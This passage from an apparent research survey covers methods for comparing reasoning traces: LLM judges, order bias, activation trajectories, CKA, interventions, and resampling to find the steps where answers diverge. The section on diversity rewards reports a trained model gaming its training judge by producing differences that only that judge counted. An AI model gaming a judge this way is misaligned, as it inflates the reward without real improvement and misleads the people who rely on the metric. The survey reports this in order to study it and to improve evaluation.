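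Sun and colleagues got a weaker result. They gave GPT-5.6 their annotators' rubric and 60 pairs of correct traces, each with one trace in English and one in Chinese. The judge's grades had a rank correlation of 0.235 with the human ratings, which was not statistically significant. The correlation for the step alignment score $S$ was 0.419. (The 0.37 reported earlier for Chinese includes ratings from a later round.) The confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't establish that $S$ is better than the judge.

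The judge never labeled a pair of traces "substantially different". For one multiple-choice question, one trace rules out every wrong option and the other identifies the right answer directly. The annotators labeled these traces substantially different, but the judge labeled them the same.

The judge matched the human majority exactly in 42.2% of cases and came within one grade in 95.6%. The second figure is weak evidence of agreement, because a judge that always answered "partially different" would score 100%. The comparison also probably covers only 45 pairs rather than 60, which makes it even less certain. The percentages match 19 and 43 out of 45 but no whole number of pairs out of 60, and the reported significance levels fit 45 pairs as well.

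### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between 85% and 42% comes from how the two teams measured success. Guessing would match about 50% of Lee and colleagues' balanced two-way labels but only about 33% of labels with three equally common grades. A correlation of 0.235 isn't directly comparable with either the 85% or the 42%.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if they could find two pairs that shared an approach and two that did not, which may have favoured problems with clearly separate methods. Sun and colleagues chose pairs across the whole range of similarity, and their questions included general knowledge, where it is harder to say what counts as a method. Their annotators agreed only moderately (0.46 in the first round), which limits the judge's score just as it limits the score of $S$.

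The rubric is another likely cause. Lee and colleagues ask about the main method and tell the judge to merge unclear cases, whereas Sun and colleagues tell annotators to choose the more different grade when unsure between two grades. A judge that tends to see similar traces as the same would do better under the first rule. Sun and colleagues' judge also had to decide how much a missing step matters, which Lee and colleagues' judge could ignore.

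Language could also contribute. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes language bias as a known problem in LLM judges but treats its effect on comparisons of two texts as an open question. Sun and colleagues tested the judge only on English–Chinese pairs, so their result can't separate the effect of language from that of the rubric.

Length and the choice of judge are less likely to explain the weaker result. Sun and colleagues' traces were short, as are the solutions Lee and colleagues print. GPT-5.6 is newer than GPT-5.2, so an outdated judge can't be the cause. A direct test would be to give one judge both prompts on the same pairs, first with both traces in English and then with one translated.

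### The order of the two traces

When judges choose the better of two texts, the order of the texts often affects the result. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on pairs of responses that contained advertising, then swapped the order within each pair. The verdicts were inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the most stable judge.

The same model can favour different positions in different tests. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries in both orders and found 329 cases where GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were inconsistent. The model chose whichever summary came second in 273 of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The size of the bias also varies between models. In the *BayesJudge* test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent in 908 cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 142.

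*DIAL* (2026) notes that the effect also depends on the task and how hard the comparison is. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality.

These results all concern preferences, and the error rates above may not carry over to questions about sameness, where there is no winner for a judge to favour. Order could still matter if the judge treats the first trace as the standard, particularly in borderline cases. A simple check is to ask twice, with the traces swapped the second time, and treat a changed verdict as unclear. When the judge is grouping solutions, the equivalent check is to shuffle them and see whether the groups stay the same.

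### Very long traces

A judge that reads two long traces has to find the method among many rechecks and abandoned attempts. LOT provides some evidence on how well a judge can do this, although its task is to identify which model wrote a trace. The traces on AIME problems averaged about 16,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues compared LOT with direct prompting, in which Llama 3.3 received a few labelled examples and then predicted which of two models had written each new trace. The table shows the range of results across five pairs of models.

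| Method | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting with examples | 40–54% |
| LOT, noting whether each behaviour occurs | 53–60% |
| LOT, counting each behaviour | 67–80% |

Guessing would give 50%, so direct prompting failed. Noting which behaviours occur helped little, and most of the gain came from counting how often each one occurs. The test set had only 15 questions, but the version of LOT that counts behaviours also did better for all five pairs of models on graduate-level science questions.

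Length seems to be part of the problem. For one pair of models, AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, direct prompting with one example was right 87% of the time on the shorter MATH-500 problems but 53% on AIME. The accuracy of counting behaviours fell only from 92% to 80%. However, the examples are also long, and three of them nearly fill Llama 3.3's input limit of 128,000 tokens, so a judge that reads only the two traces might do better. Judges newer than Llama 3.3 may also handle long inputs better.

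The lists seem fairly reliable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure five times on one pair of models, the resulting behaviours fell into 17 themes, 11 of which appeared in at least four runs. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) tested how well the same Llama model labelled 1,633 reasoning steps with six types of thinking, such as remembering and evaluating. The model's agreement with each of two people was about 0.91, slightly higher than the two people's agreement with each other (0.89). The model had already divided the traces into steps before the people labelled them, so the test doesn't cover mistakes in that division.

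A list of behaviours doesn't describe an approach, because it can include behaviours unrelated to the method. LOT found that Seed-Coder-8B, a model trained for programming, wrote a Python function to solve 20% of the MATH-500 problems, which could well count as a different tool. It also found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checks the format of its answer, which has nothing to do with the method. To compare approaches, the judge should list the methods each trace uses, note which ones it abandons, and identify the one that produces the answer. Identifying the steps that actually changed the answer is a separate task.

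### When the measure becomes a training target

Some researchers reward a model for varied solutions during training, to stop it from settling on a single method. To test whether this works, Lee and colleagues estimate how many approaches appear on average among 16 correct solutions. If the judge sorts $M$ correct solutions into groups of size $n_i$, the estimate is

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

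Each term is the chance that a random sample of 16 of the $M$ solutions includes at least one from group $i$. With 64 correct solutions split into groups of 60 and 4, the larger group always appears and the smaller one appears 69% of the time, so the coverage is 1.69.

Rahman and colleagues use a different score, which depends on how evenly the solutions are spread over the groups. It equals 1 both for 16 solutions in two groups of eight and for 16 solutions that all differ, so it can't show whether a model uses two approaches or sixteen.

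Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. Its coverage was 2.302 before training and 1.786 after ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. When they added a BLEU-based reward for textual variety, coverage was 1.519. The model's text became more varied during that training, but 80.6% of the increase came from greater variation between solutions that used the same approach.

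The textual reward clearly failed to preserve the original range of approaches, but it may not have made the loss of range worse. The figures of 1.786 and 1.519 come from one training run each. Over three runs, the averages were 1.707 and 1.613, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 for both. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the original runs, the figures were nearly equal, at 1.791 and 1.756.

Lee and colleagues then directly rewarded the model for using different approaches. During training, a second judge, Qwen3.5-35B, grouped the correct solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of $n$ received a bonus that shrank as $n$ grew. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, eight solutions in one group receive 2.8 in total, while eight in separate groups receive 8. The model therefore gets more reward whenever the judge splits a group, even if the approaches are the same.

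| Training | Coverage according to GPT-5.2 | Coverage according to Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| Correct answers only | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Bonus of $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$ | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of $1/n$ | 1.492 | 1.708 |

GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, counted fewer approaches after training with any of the bonuses than after ordinary training. It counted more approaches than Qwen3.5-35B did for the first two versions of the model, but fewer for all three versions trained with a bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that only the training judge counts.

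The reversal supports that explanation, although it doesn't show which differences the model learned to produce. The exploitation also had little benefit, since coverage measured with the training judge stayed close to its level after ordinary training. The experiment used only one size of model, so larger models may behave differently. Anyone who compares traces from a model trained this way should use a judge that had no role in the training, and read some of the solutions that the two judges group differently.

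## Comparing the model's internal activations

The methods so far compare only the text of two traces. Activations are part of the model's computation, so comparing them might also show whether the model worked in the same way both times. Researchers turn each trace's activations into a path and compare where the paths go and how they bend. Checking only whether the values match wouldn't be enough, because a change of wording alone changes them.

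### From a trace to a path

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers at every token position. In Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers, so it marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A researcher can turn a trace into a path through this space by picking a layer, splitting the trace into steps and reducing each step to one point. With one point per sentence, the average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' mathematics collection would give a path of about 144 points.

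Papers get the points in different ways. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the final-layer activations of all the tokens in a step. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses only the token just before the next step begins. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) records every tenth token, regardless of steps, at five evenly spaced layers.

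Comparing activations at an early layer could miss a difference that is clear in later ones. Lihao Sun and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise which numbered step an activation came from. For step 5, accuracy at the first layer was between 0.58 and 0.77, depending on the version of the model, and it passed 0.90 only after layer 6.

Averaging over too much text also hides differences. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 204 puzzles about combining four numbers to make 24. They tested how well text embeddings and activations separated different solutions. Averages over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing, and averages over the answer alone had 0.94. The high score for answers is unsurprising, since an answer such as 7 × 5 − 10 − 1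 spells out the solution, but the low score for whole responses suggests that a single average over a long trace reveals little about its method.

### Position, velocity and curvature

Let $h_i$ be the activation at token $i$, and let $S_t$ be the set of tokens in step $t$. With Zhou and colleagues' averaging, the position, velocity and curvature of a path are

$$y_t=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}h_i,\qquad v_t=y_{t+1}-y_t,\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{2\sqrt{1-\cos(v_{t-1},v_t)^2}}{\lVert y_{t+1}-y_{t-1}\rVert}$$

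Velocity is the change in activations from one step to the next. Curvature measures how sharply the path of activations bends, and equals 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three neighbouring points on the path.

Three short paths in two dimensions show how these measures differ:

- Red: (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1)
- Blue: (−9, 10), (−8, 10), (−8, 11)
- Green: (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1)

The blue path is the red one moved 10 units left and 10 units up. The two lie far apart, but both go one unit right and then one unit up, so their velocities are identical. The green path starts and ends at the same points as the red one but goes up first and then right.

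| Pair | Position (average cosine) | Velocity (average cosine) | Curvature of each path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | −0.49 | 1 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Red and green | 0.90 | 0 | 1.41 and 1.41 |

The red and blue paths could stand for the same argument in English and in Chinese, if the language only shifts the whole path. The red and green paths resemble traces A and B, which take the same two steps in a different order. Comparing velocities step by step would make this harmless swap look like a complete change of direction. Curvature is the same for all three paths because it doesn't depend on direction. It is also 0 for both a path that continues straight and one that reverses along the same line.

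### The same logic on different topics

Zhou and colleagues tested whether velocity and curvature reflect the logic of an argument. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one on 20 topics (such as weather or sports) and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They fed the resulting 2,430 texts to five small Qwen models and Llama 3 8B, and measured the similarity between texts that shared a skeleton, a topic or a language. They measured similarity in curvature as the correlation between the two paths' curvature values.

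| Measure and model | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Position, Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Velocity, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Velocity, Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Curvature, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Velocity, Qwen3 0.6B, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
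| Curvature, Qwen3 0.6B, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Position mostly reflects the language, while velocity and curvature reflect the logic more than the topic or language. The other four models showed the same pattern. However, a velocity similarity of 0.17 is still low. These figures are also averages over many pairs, so they don't show how often two texts with different logic score higher than two with the same logic, which we would need to know to judge a single pair.

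The result may also have a simpler explanation. GPT-5 rewrote each skeleton step by step, so each step probably has a similar length and similar connecting words, such as "therefore", across versions. These features could make the paths bend in similar places. The shuffled texts rule this out only if all versions of a skeleton were shuffled in the same order. If each text had its own random order, the shuffling would also have mismatched the lengths and connecting words.

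The models in this experiment only read the texts. Zhou and colleagues state that they study understanding, not generation, so the figures don't show what happens when a model works out its own solution.

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (*Truth as a Trajectory*, 2026) call Zhou and colleagues' analysis "largely theoretical" and focused on idealised logic. They tested whether velocity, curvature and similar measures could distinguish correct from incorrect answers on ordinary benchmarks. Velocity did best with Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure worked consistently across tasks and models. This is only indirect evidence against Zhou and colleagues, because the measures track activations from layer to layer and were tested on correctness rather than logical form.

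*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reuses the curvature measure to compare four kinds of model on arguments of increasing depth, but it does not replicate the original experiment. Curvature was most stable in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and least stable in Qwen.

*Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) provides better support for comparing changes between states. In its embeddings of algebra solutions, single states grouped by problem, while the transitions between them grouped by operation, such as addition or factorisation.

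For our four traces, velocity would at best identify A and D as similar, because they share a logical form. It would be a poor way to find D's mistake. Curvature couldn't be compared, because a path with three points has only one curvature value and a correlation needs several.

### Different approaches to the same problem

Zhou and colleagues changed the topic and kept the logic, whereas Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, varied the approach to each problem. For each of 50 mathematics problems, they wrote a plain prompt, two paraphrases of it, and several prompts that asked for different valid approaches (130 approach prompts in total). They summarised each solution's activations as one list of averages, not a path. An algorithm then clustered the solutions without information about the approach.

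In seven of eight model conditions, asking for a different approach moved the solution to another cluster, while paraphrasing the prompt mostly did not. This is the most direct evidence that activations vary with the approach, but the test was lenient. A model passed if the solutions from its approach prompts fell into at least two clusters for half of the problems, and 70% of the solutions from paraphrased prompts stayed in the same cluster as the plain prompt's solution.

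If a model had a 30% chance of leaving the plain prompt's cluster on any new prompt, whether a paraphrase or an approach prompt, its paraphrases would just meet the 70% threshold. The chance that three approach prompts don't all land in one cluster would be at least $1-0.7^3-0.3^3=0.63$, so the model would pass the approach-prompt threshold too. The real results may be well above the thresholds, but a fairer test would count changes in the same way for both kinds of prompt.

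A new approach also changes the text of the solution, for example from equations to a list of cases, while a paraphrased prompt may leave the text almost unchanged. The clusters could therefore reflect differences already visible in the text. To check whether the activations add anything, we could cluster text embeddings of the same solutions and see whether they separate the approaches equally well.

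### Paths to correct and incorrect answers

Lihao Sun and colleagues compared activation paths by outcome. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K's school-level word problems in numbered steps and measured how far the final-layer activations moved between steps.

| Move | Average distance, correct solutions | Average distance, incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
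| Last step to answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The model's activations moved almost the same distance for correct and incorrect solutions at the start, but different distances at the end. A classifier trained on late-step features predicted whether the answer would be correct with an average AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.83 across layers and a peak of 0.87. Early-step features reached only about 0.63.

This separates groups of solutions by outcome, but it does not show that two given traces use different reasoning. Traces A, B and C would all be in the correct group, although C uses a different approach. D would be in the incorrect group, although it uses the same approach as A.

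The late features also include the activation just before the answer, when the model has finished reasoning. That activation alone gave an average AUC of 0.81, so adding the last move along the path improved the result by only 0.02. Length wasn't the main reason the classifier worked, because the AUC barely fell when the researchers balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions. But the classifier transferred poorly, with its AUC dropping from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder mathematics, 0.64 on general knowledge questions and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions without the fixed format.

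Another problem is that the model wrote only one solution per question, so the correct and incorrect solutions came from different questions. A classifier could do well just by recognising hard questions. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sampling 32 traces per question from four models. It trained classifiers on activations from 15% of the way through each trace, then measured the AUC across questions and between traces for the same question.

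| Benchmark | Across questions | Within the same question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the early signal therefore reflected the question rather than the trace. He, Xiong and colleagues also found that early activations could predict eventual success even at points where the model was almost never right if forced to answer.

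Activations late in the trace give a more robust signal. A classifier trained on activations just before the answer, using the same Llama model as Lihao Sun and colleagues, had a within-question AUC of 0.71 on GSM8K, 0.83 on MATH and 0.65 on the logic puzzles. These activations help distinguish a correct trace from an incorrect one for the same question, but by then the text usually contains the mistake as well.

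### Correcting for length

Many properties of a path depend on how long it is. Gjølbye and colleagues study directness, which is the straight-line distance between the path's ends divided by the distance travelled:

$$D=\frac{\lVert h_T-h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

After $T$ equal steps in random directions, a path ends up about $\sqrt{T}$ steps from its start, so its directness is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. Two traces of these lengths would differ about tenfold by this measure even if the same random process produced both.

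To correct for trace length, the researchers fitted a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of length, and used only the difference between the actual and predicted directness. With this measure, they compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training, on 500 problems in each of three fields.

The correction reversed the main result on competitive programming problems, changing the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. The paths on harder problems were more direct than expected for their length, although they had seemed to wander more before the correction. For the models without reasoning training, the corrected correlation was −0.04. The difference between the two groups was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and almost absent in logic problems (+0.26 and +0.24).

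The same problem may affect *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that correct traces cover more distance and bend less than incorrect ones. The paper divides the distance between a path's ends by the number of tokens, which tends to give long traces low scores. If incorrect traces are longer on average, part of the difference could come from length alone.

This correction needs many traces, because two are not enough to estimate how length affects a measure. For a single pair, we could sample perhaps a hundred traces of the same problem, fit the line to them and see whether the pair still differs after the correction. If one trace is longer because it uses a slower method, correcting for length also removes some of the real difference between the traces.

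### Matching the right steps

Comparing paths point by point assumes that step 2 of one trace corresponds to step 2 of the other. But step 2 adds up the multiples of 3 in trace A and gives the total of all the numbers in trace B. In longer traces, step 2 may be part of the set-up in one and the main calculation in the other.

He, Xiong and colleagues match steps by relative progress instead. They divide each trace into $K$ phases and assign step $j$ of a trace with $L$ steps to phase

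$$b=1+\text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{L-1}\right)$$

With five phases, the steps of a three-step trace go to phases 1, 3 and 5, so its second step is compared with the third step of a five-step trace.

Activations grouped more clearly by phase than by step number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between labels and clusters was 0.36 for step numbers and 0.53 for phases. But the step-number score comes from traces of different questions and the phase score from traces of the same question, so the gain may not be due to the phases alone.

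Relative progress is also only a rough guide to what a step does. If one trace reaches the answer halfway through and the rest of it is checking, while another reaches the answer at the end, their middle phases have little in common. A better method would match steps by content first, as in step alignment, and then compare their activations.

Even well-matched steps can have different activations if they occur at different points in a trace. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines planning puzzles whose actions have disguised names. As the model reasoned, its activations for each action became more similar across naming schemes, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The same action could therefore have quite different activations early and late in one trace.

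### Reasoning without text

Some experimental models pass activations directly from one reasoning step to the next without writing any text. Path comparisons would be especially useful here, since there is no trace to read. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested such comparisons on a small model, GPT-2, trained with COCONUT, a method for producing models of this kind. Each path had six points.

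Paths to correct and incorrect answers were nearly identical. Average curvature, here the sum of the turning angles, was 9.32 for correct answers and 9.38 for incorrect ones (p = 0.161). Only one of four measures differed significantly, a measure of how far the points spread from their centre, and the effect was small.

The curvature values suggest why. Six points give four turns, so the average turn was about 134 degrees and the path kept doubling back. The model uses two points for each reasoning step, and the researchers found that the two kinds form separate clusters, so the path probably jumps between the clusters whatever the model is computing. GPT-2 also got only about 31% of the problems right, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason in text. It does show that a path can have a clear shape unrelated to whether the reasoning succeeds.

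### Comparing two different models

So far, both traces have come from the same model. Activations from different models can't be compared directly. They may differ in length, such as 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one model has no particular connection to the tenth number in another. Two models could arrange the same information in the same pattern but along different directions, and the cosine similarity of their activations would be near 0.

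Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing patterns of similarity. Both models process the same $n$ texts. Each text becomes a row in a table of activations, $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other. After subtracting the average of each column, a program calculates

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high if texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It doesn't change if someone rotates, mirrors, shifts or uniformly rescales all the activations of one model.

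That makes CKA less suitable for comparing two traces from the same model, where a direction means the same thing in both. For example, the red and green paths have a CKA of 1 because they are mirror images, even though their velocities have nothing in common.

CKA also needs matching rows, so if two models write different traces, we can either have both models read both traces or match the steps first and use only the matched ones. When there are few rows and each contains many numbers, the standard formula gives high scores even to unrelated data. For example, two unrelated 144-sentence traces with random activations of 4,096 numbers per sentence would have a CKA of about 0.97. Real activations are less random, so the effect is smaller, but we still need to compare each score with the score for deliberately mismatched steps.

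Two sets of activations can have a lot in common even when their CKA score is moderate. Lihao Sun and colleagues found a CKA of about 0.48 between numbered and free-form solutions from one model, yet classifiers trained on the numbered solutions recognised the corresponding stages of the free-form ones with accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93.

### Access and interventions

All these comparisons need access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so outside researchers can only use them on models with downloadable weights. Researchers can collect the activations after the trace is written by feeding the saved prompt and trace back into the model, as Goudarzi and colleagues do. The activations can take up a lot of storage. Gjølbye and colleagues' archive is about 3 terabytes, even though it covers only every tenth token at five layers.

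A researcher who doesn't have the model's weights can build a path from text embeddings instead. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) does this by embedding overlapping windows of text with a commercial embedding model. This path shows how the text develops but contains no direct information about the activations of the model that wrote it.

A difference in activations may have no effect on the answer. Activations also reflect language, layout and position in the text, and later layers may not use much of this information. Jiang and colleagues partly address the problem by giving more weight to differences that change the scores of possible next tokens. Probes, which are classifiers applied to the activations, can sometimes read an answer before the text states it, but the model may not use the information they find. To show that a difference matters, researchers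 have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

He, Xiong and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B. For each phase, they found the direction that best separated successful traces from unsuccessful ones, then pushed the activations in that direction while the model was writing. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6%. These percentages fit a test of 150 questions in which the intervention corrected 12 wrong answers and made 4 right ones wrong. On the logic puzzles, the percentages fit 11 answers corrected and 10 made wrong, so the intervention changed answers but hardly improved accuracy. Any disturbance will change some answers, so the intervention must be compared with random pushes of the same size.

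The effect also depended on the phase. Successful and unsuccessful traces were generally easiest to tell apart in late phases, but on GSM8K, pushing only in phase 4 or only in phase 5 changed no outcomes. Pushing only in phase 1 raised accuracy to 83.3%. By the late phases, the text already contained most of the results that determine the answer, so the clearest difference between two paths can be one that no longer affects the answer.

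Other interventions have had mixed results. Lihao Sun and colleagues pushed activations back towards the average correct path whenever they strayed too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems but hardly changed on problems with five or fewer steps. Gjølbye and colleagues pushed activations along a direction that predicts difficulty, but stronger pushes did not produce larger changes in the path.

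A researcher could test traces A and D in a similar way. They could replace the activations at the step where D adds up the multiples of 3 with those from the matching step in A, then let the model continue. If the answer moves from 126 towards 147, and activations from an unrelated step have no such effect, then the difference at that step influences the answer. The replacement has to cover every token in the step, or the model can still use the 84 from the unchanged tokens.

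## Finding the step where the conclusions part

Traces A and D share a method and nearly all their words, but A's final answer is 147 and D's is 126. Finding the step that caused the disagreement is easy when the traces have three steps but hard when they have several hundred.

### Three points of divergence

The point where two traces diverge can mean where the text first differs, where the content first differs, or where the likely answer changes. The texts of A and D first differ after the number 15 in the list of multiples, where A has "and 18" and D has a comma. The content first differs a few words later, where D includes 21 in the list. The likely answer may change even later, because the model might often correct this out-of-range number after writing it, so 147 could remain the most likely answer until the sum of 84 appears in D.

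All three points fall within step M, so a comparison of whole steps would find the right step whichever point it used. In longer traces, the three points can be far apart. A model might state a wrong result in step 40, remain likely to correct it for another fifty steps, and then build on it in step 90. A and C differ in text and content from the first sentence, but the likely answer never changes because both beginnings lead to 147.

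Small differences in wording can still matter. D's comma makes it more likely that another number will follow 18. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such cases in short answers by GPT-3.5. They call a token a "forking token" if drawing another likely token in its place leads to a very different outcome. In one school-level word problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by", even though the parenthesis only introduced information that the solution didn't need.

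### Resampling after every step

Finding where the likely answer changes takes rollouts from the end of every step. The share of them that end in a chosen answer is the prefix value, $v_t$ for the text up to step $t$. Du, Hoyle and colleagues, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by the change in this value. They call it the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

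$$\text{advantage}_t=v_t-v_{t-1}$$

The table shows assumed values for trace D, with 147 as the chosen answer.

| Where the prefix of D ends | Share of rollouts ending in 147 |
|---|---|
| before the first step | 0.90 |
| after the total of 210 | 0.92 |
| after "12, 15" | 0.92 |
| after the comma that follows 15 | 0.75 |
| after "18 and 21" | 0.60 |
| after the sum of 84 | 0.10 |
| after the answer of 126 | 0.00 |

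Measured by whole steps, the advantage is +0.02 for T, −0.82 for M and −0.10 for R. Within M, the largest drop comes at the sum of 84, even though the mistake is the 21.

The choice of answer affects the result. Du and colleagues sometimes use the correct answer, but mostly use the one the trace itself reached. For a pair of traces with different answers, it makes sense to track both answers. If the share for 147 falls while the share for 126 stays low, the step has led the model away from A's answer but not yet to D's.

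Two steps with similar wording can have very different advantages. In one trace on a competition geometry problem, the model twice writes that it may have made an error. The first such step, about the set-up of the problem, doesn't change the prefix value. The second, 85 steps later, is about the coordinates of one point. It reveals a wrong sign and raises the value from about 52% to about 94%.

A jump that large is easy to detect, but smaller ones can come from chance. With $n$ rollouts per prefix, the standard error of an advantage is

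$$\sqrt{\frac{v_{t-1}(1-v_{t-1})}{n}+\frac{v_t(1-v_t)}{n}}$$

With 50 rollouts per value and both values near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{0.005+0.005}=0.1$. For T and M in trace D it is about 0.06, so the drop of 0.82 is certainly real, but the rise of 0.02 could easily be noise.

Long traces make the problem worse because they offer more chances for a false alarm. If the value of a 144-sentence trace stayed at exactly 0.5 throughout, about seven sentences would still appear to change it by 0.2 or more. Adding rollouts improves detection only slowly. Du and colleagues calculate that with 50 rollouts per prefix, a comparison of two neighbouring prefixes reliably detects only changes of at least about 0.28, and that detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per prefix.

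### Separating jumps from noise

Changepoint detection gets more out of the same rollouts by pooling neighbouring prefixes. It assumes that the prefix value stays level for a stretch, jumps, and then stays level again. If $K$ of the $N$ rollouts in a stretch end in the chosen answer, and $\hat p=K/N$, the cost of treating the stretch as level is

$$C=-\big[K\ln\hat p+(N-K)\ln(1-\hat p)\big]$$

A program looks for the division with the lowest total score, including a fixed penalty for each boundary. Du and colleagues mostly use a penalty of 6. Suppose the value is 0.9 for ten prefixes and 0.8 for the next ten, with 50 rollouts each. Before the penalty, the score is 422.7 if all twenty form one stretch and 412.7 if they are split. The drop of 10 exceeds the penalty, so the program places a boundary. If each level lasted only two prefixes, the score would drop by 2 and the program would not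 place one.

A step is consequential if it meets two further conditions. There must be at least a 95% probability that the change is larger than 0.1, and the data must locate the change at exactly one step. Of the 17,310 boundaries the program found, 7,563 met both conditions, with a median change of about 0.31.

The researchers tested the method on simulated traces with known jumps. It found the exact step for 73% to 77% of jumps of 0.2 and 96% of jumps of 0.3. It wrongly labelled a step in fewer than 4 of 10,000 traces with no jump. Testing each step separately found only 38% to 42% of the jumps of 0.2 and produced a false alarm in 14% to 25% of the traces with no jump.

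They also split the real rollouts into two halves, using one to select steps and the other to test them. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps held up, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps found by separate tests. A jump between neighbouring prefixes that is picked only because it is the largest will therefore probably shrink or disappear with new rollouts.

The method's main weakness is that it often attributes a gradual change to a single step. In simulations where a value rose evenly over five steps, the program did this in 81% of cases. The researchers estimate that such gradual changes occur in at most 13% of traces from the model they tested with its thinking mode on, and less often with it off.

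Consequential steps are rare. They made up 1.8% of steps in one test set and 2.3% in another with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with thinking mode on. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the method discards changes it can't assign to one step and misses many small ones.

Bigelow and colleagues use a related method on single tokens. They measure how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started, then look for sudden changes in that distance. GPT-3.5's answers had at least one such change in 27% of school-level word problems, 43% of multiple-choice knowledge questions and none of the simple puzzles about coin flips. These shares are rough because they tested only 30 examples per task. The method can also miss a change. If the model starts evenly split between three answers, certainty in the first is as far from the start as certainty in the second, so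 a switch from one to the other wouldn't show up.

### Cost and binary search

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' mathematics collection has 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence add up to 14,400 rollouts. On average, each rollout generates about half of a trace, which brings the total to about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues describe the compute required as the main limitation of the approach.

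Testing fewer prefixes with fewer rollouts saves compute. *Forking Fast* (2026) does this and uses changepoint detection to estimate the full curve. The method relies on the finding that the distribution of answers usually stays stable for long stretches and then changes suddenly.

A binary search tests even fewer prefixes. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) use one to find the first error in a wrong solution. They cut the solution in the middle and sample rollouts that continue from the first half. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, they assume that the first half is sound and search the second half. Otherwise they search the first half. For a trace of 144 steps, this means testing about 8 prefixes instead of 144.

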